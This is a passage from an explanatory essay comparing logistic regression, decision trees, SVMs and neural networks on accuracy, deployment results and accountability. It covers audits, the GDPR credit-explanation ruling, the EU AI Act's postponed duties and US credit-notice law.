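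The asthma rule was readable but as wrong as whatever the network had learned, and it took doctors who knew the hospitals' habits to recognise the error. Deleting the asthma term could also leave part of the error in the model, because a related feature, such as wheezing, may carry the same information. A SHAP plot of the network would probably have shown the asthma effect too, although such post hoc methods hardly existed in the 1990s. Even then, correcting one effect inside a network is much harder than redrawing a curve.

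### Missing outcomes and new hospitals

Loan records can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people with low incomes apply to a bank, and it approves only the 100 who have a guarantor. Of these, 95 repay. If 700 of the 900 people it refused would also have repaid, the repayment rate for the whole group would be 79.5%. But the rate in the bank's records is 95%, so a model trained on them might treat a low income as a sign of low risk, especially if the records don't mention guarantors.

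Baesens and colleagues list data that covers only accepted applicants among the problems that could make a pretrained model unsuitable for a lender. This problem affects every model family, and ordinary test data can't reveal it because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. With a readable model, a loan officer can at least question a strange weight.

Published comparisons are also selective. Rudin argues that reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly. Christodoulou and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, although carelessness could produce the same pattern.

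A model can also perform worse at a site it was not trained on. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third system. About one in three X-rays from one of the first two systems showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other, so recognising the hospital system helped to predict pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

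Rudin uses this study to argue for interpretable models, because the network had used the word "portable", which some X-ray machines print on the image. But simple models also fail at new sites. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis alarm, a form of logistic regression sold by the software company Epic, at a hospital. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the hospital test found an AUC of 0.63, and the alarm missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

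### X-rays, and what happens after deployment

Logistic regression, decision trees and SVMs are practically ruled out for reading X-rays and other scans because they do badly on raw pixels, as in the brain scan study by Herm and colleagues. Hu and colleagues likewise accept that machine learning is clearly better on medical images and text. The three simpler families can still use a radiologist's notes on a scan, such as the size and shape of a lump, but then a person has to read every image first. A hospital that wants scans read automatically is therefore choosing between neural networks, and it can apply Rudin's rule only by preferring a more interpretable one.

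None of these comparisons between model families followed people after a model went into use. Only one of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review estimated whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm.

Researchers have compared deployed models with usual care rather than with each other. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a logistic regression alarm for deteriorating patients in 19 US hospitals. Among patients who reached the alarm threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running. In a randomised trial of about 16,000 patients in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to read electrocardiograms and warn doctors about patients at high risk. In the group with warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

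Logistic regression and neural networks can therefore both be part of a system that saves lives, but these results don't show which works better, because the patients, the alarms and the staff's responses all differed. To compare them, a hospital would have to give some wards alarms from a logistic regression and similar wards alarms from a neural network, with the same instructions to staff, and count the deaths in each group.

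## Accountability: what law and audits require of each model

When a bank refuses a loan, the customer may want to know who is responsible, what the reasons were and how to challenge them. Tables that rate models on accountability imply that the answers depend partly on the type of model. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) discusses ten interactions between properties such as accuracy, robustness and explainability, but leaves out accountability because it is hard to quantify and closely tied to transparency. The paper uses "transparency" to mean disclosing details such as the type of algorithm, the training data and the test results.

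A lender can disclose or withhold these details for any of the four model families. Sanderson and colleagues describe accountability as identifying the people or organisations responsible for each part of a system, which doesn't depend on the model family either. The trust-scoring tool by Huertas Celdran and colleagues gives accountability a numerical score, but it measures training methods and paperwork.

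### Accountability without full transparency

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that an authority can hold a system to account without seeing everything inside it. Their first goal is procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announces its rules and applies them consistently. Publishing source code is a poor way to show this, because the code for a machine learning system reveals the training method but not the decision rule, which comes from the data. Even if a bank's customer has read the whole rule, they can't tell whether the bank used it in their case.

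One solution is a cryptographic commitment. In January, the bank runs its finished model file through a hash function and gives the resulting short fingerprint to its regulator. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. When a customer complains in March, the regulator asks for the file, checks that it matches the fingerprint and reruns the decision. The public never sees the model. The method works for all four model families. The bank should add a secret random number to the file before hashing it, because someone could otherwise work out a very small model by trying likely weights until the fingerprints matched.

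Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the bank prove that a decision came from the committed model while keeping the model secret. These proofs need far more computation for a large network than for a short formula.

A rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a hospital could have committed to the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, applied it to every patient and passed every check.

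Critics of opaque models see this as the main problem. Courts and regulators often review a decision by examining how someone reached it, and a customer can't dispute the reasons for a decision without knowing them. If the bank can show only that its network produced a score of −0.575, the customer can correct a wrong income figure but can't challenge the reasoning. In Bovens's terms, the forum can question the bank but can't judge its answer. Kroll and colleagues don't want to ban any type of model, but they point out that choosing a system nobody can interpret is a design decision, so a regulator could ask the bank to justify it.

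### One refused loan, step by step

Suppose an applicant with income 1.0 and debt 0.95 complains about a refusal. All four of the bank's example models would have refused this loan. Logistic regression gives a score of −0.4, the SVM −0.14 and the network −0.575, and the tree refuses because the debt is above 0.6. An auditor would check the following:

| Step | What the auditor checks | Does the family matter? |
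|---|---|---|
| Input record | The income and debt on file match the application | No |
| Feature processing | The bank converted the dollar amounts correctly | Slightly |
| Model version | The archived model is the one that was in use that day | Slightly |
| Score | Rerunning the model gives the same score | Hardly |
| Threshold | Someone with the authority to do so approved the cut-off | Slightly |
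| Human review | An officer with the power to overrule the model looked at the case | Possibly |
| Reasons given | The letter gives the reasons that the model relied on | Yes |

The bank has to keep the averages and standard deviations it used to process features in training, because an auditor who uses updated figures will get a different score even from the right model. Suppose average income was $60,000 when the bank trained the model, with a standard deviation of $20,000. An income of $80,000 then became 1.0. If the bank has since updated the average to $64,000, the same income becomes 0.8. A tree can avoid this problem by comparing dollars with a threshold in dollars.

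The bank can archive each version of its logistic regression as three numbers. An SVM is harder to archive because its support vectors are real borrowers' records. If one of those borrowers asks the bank to delete their data, the bank may be unable to do so without destroying evidence about past decisions.

A saved model of any of the four types gives the same score for the same inputs, apart from rounding. Large neural networks can differ in the last few digits on different hardware, but this matters only for an applicant almost exactly at the cut-off. If the bank's policy sets a minimum probability, the auditor of an SVM also needs the formula that converted the SVM's score to a probability.

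Human review of any of these models is worthless if the officer spends 20 seconds on each case and never overrules the model. A readable model might help a careful officer, but in experiments where people estimated apartment prices with a model's help, those who could see its weights were less likely to correct its worst errors.

For logistic regression, the auditor can read the reasons for a decision from the calculation. Compared with an average applicant, this one gained 1.0 for income and lost 1.9 for debt, so debt is the main reason. The tree's reason is that the debt exceeds 0.6. The SVM and the network need a post hoc method such as SHAP. Calculated in the same simple way as before, SHAP gives +0.29 for income and −0.71 for debt in the network. The auditor can check this by lowering the debt and running the network again, but checking that an explanation is faithful takes far more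 work with 200 features than with two.

### Training the same model again

An auditor may also want to retrain the model to confirm that the bank built it as claimed. The type of model matters more for retraining than for rerunning a saved model. Training a logistic regression or an SVM has no local optima worse than the best one, so two good programs given the same data and settings, including the usual penalty on large weights, should produce almost the same model.

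A neural network usually starts from random weights and processes the training cases in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a different network. Two such networks can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual applicants. Recording the seed helps the auditor reproduce the network, but the auditor may also need the same software and hardware. The auditor should also ask how many networks the bank trained, because a developer could try a hundred seeds and keep the network that gave the most convenient result.

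Training an ordinary tree involves little randomness, but trees are unstable, and removing a few records can change even the first question. Suppose the bank has 1,000 past borrowers and chooses the tree's first question by counting errors. A question about debt misclassifies 200 borrowers, and one about income misclassifies 201. The bank then deletes the records of two borrowers whom only the income question misclassified. The income question now misclassifies 199 and becomes the first question, which may change every question below it. Deleting the same records would normally change a logistic regression's weights only slightly, although they can change more when two features are closely correlated.

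The auditor can still reconstruct the old decision if the bank has kept the original model. But after the bank retrains its tree, a customer who applies again may be told that the problem is income, when last month it was debt, even though nothing about the customer has changed. A lender that retrains often may therefore find a logistic regression easier to defend than a tree, though both are readable.

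### The right to an explanation in European law

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The dispute led the EU's highest court to rule in February 2025 on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

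According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

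The bank therefore couldn't meet this duty by sending its refused applicant the formula x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, although that is the entire logistic regression. It could, however, give the kind of explanation the court suggested for any of its models, by rerunning them with one value changed:

| Model | Debt needed for approval, with income at 1.0 | Income needed for approval, with debt at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
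| Logistic regression | below 0.75 | above 1.40 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 or less | no income is enough |
| SVM | below 0.75 | above 1.10 |
| Neural network | below 0.57 | above 2.15 |

These figures may not be enough for a large network, because the customer must also be able to understand how the firm used their data. The press release does not name any model family as required or forbidden.

A firm can't avoid giving an explanation by claiming that its model is a trade secret. It must show the information it claims is secret to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This resembles Kroll and colleagues' proposal in that an authority can examine a model that the public never sees.

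### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems to log events automatically and allow human oversight, and must tell the businesses that use them how to interpret the output. Those businesses must keep the logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if a borrower defaults after three years.

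These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as the reasons.

Even then, a high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could introduce a neural network in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting the new duties. How many existing models stay exempt will depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

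Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and has not been postponed. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can use the right yet. The GDPR right doesn't depend on that classification.

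None of these duties requires or bans a model family. The European Union's technology codes for the organisations that will check AI systems also classify ordinary machine learning mainly by the type of data, such as structured data, text or images. A decision tree and a neural network that use the same table of loan data would both come under structured data.

### Whether logistic regression counts as AI

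The model family could still determine whether the AI Act applies. Banks rely heavily on logistic regression for credit scoring and have lobbied to keep it outside the Act's definition of AI. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told EU countries it considered such techniques AI. Two months later, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the official guidelines.

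The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) do not fully settle whether logistic regression counts as an AI system. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, and they name linear and logistic regression as examples. Banks read this as excluding logistic regression itself, but it could exclude only systems that make such methods run faster. The examples that follow, weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, have little in common with loan decisions.

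The same guidelines class learning from labelled cases as an AI technique and give fraud detection as an example. They are not binding, and the European Commission rules out any automatic list of what counts as AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression is covered when organisations use it to make decisions about people.

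In March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to state that generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, are not high-risk when used on their own for credit scoring. It argued that people can fully explain these models through a small, stable set of parameters, and that banks already face close supervision. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a lobbying paper, makes a similar case and reports signs that the EU's AI Office may be reconsidering the exclusion.

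The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the list of high-risk uses. Draft guidelines from May 2026 classify credit-scoring systems by their intended purpose, according to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. These guidelines apply only to systems that count as AI, so they don't settle whether logistic regression does.

The central bank's argument is strongest for a model with a few readable features. It is a weaker reason to remove the other duties, because a readable model can still do harm, as the logistic regressions for reoffending and sepsis did. Logs and human oversight are useful in both situations.

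The banks' case also depends on how a lender uses the model. The European Central Bank would not exempt a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system. The German Banking Industry Committee accepts that a regression can belong to an AI system when other methods keep generating new features for it. The committee also lists the controls that banks place around their models, such as independent review, version records and regular testing, all of which a bank could apply to a neural network.

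If the exclusion stands, logistic regression, which many people would consider the most accountable model, will carry the fewest duties under the AI Act. A customer refused by an automated decision based on logistic regression would still have the right to an explanation under the GDPR.

### Credit notices and bank supervision

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

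Regulation B neither requires nor bans any model family. A lender may use a neural network if the lender can give accurate reasons for each refusal. For a large network, the lender must choose a post hoc explanation method and be able to show that its explanations match what the network did.

Even with logistic regression, the principal reason for a refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the lender refuses someone with income −0.9 and debt 0.3. Compared with the average applicant, this person's income lowers the score by 0.9 points and debt lowers it by 0.6, so the main reason is low income. If the people who only just passed have an average income of −0.4 and an average debt of 0, income lowers the score by 0.5 points and debt still lowers it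 by 0.6, so the main reason is debt. Both answers are correct, and the lender should choose one method and record it.

Bank supervisors also check models to make sure the bank itself is safe. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance that told banks to document their models, monitor their results and have independent experts challenge them. The guidance shaped practice for more than a decade. Its definition of a model was broad enough to include all four families, and it did not favour any.

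The European Central Bank applies stricter expectations to complex models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. It exempts generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, from those expectations. This makes a logistic regression easier to get through supervision but doesn't ban neural networks.

The AI Act doesn't treat these capital models as high-risk, although they are closely linked to the credit-scoring models it does cover. The European Central Bank warns that two authorities could review the linked models at different times and give a bank conflicting instructions.

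### Military principles

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including traceability. Under this principle, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Under NATO's 2021 principles, AI applications should similarly be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for review and validation.

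Neither set of principles specifies a model family, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for judgement. A network that recognises vehicles in drone footage could meet the American principle if it had full test records and well-trained operators, whereas an undocumented decision tree would not.

### Court cases about secret scores

Two well-known American cases concerned secrecy rather than a missing explanation, the issue in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but required written warnings about their limits and said a score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence.

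In Houston, teachers sued over performance scores that the school district used in decisions about dismissing them. A private company calculated the scores and kept its software secret. In 2017, a federal judge let part of the case go ahead because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The scores came from linear statistical models, which are much closer to logistic regression than to a neural network, but the company's secrecy still prevented the teachers from seeing the calculation.
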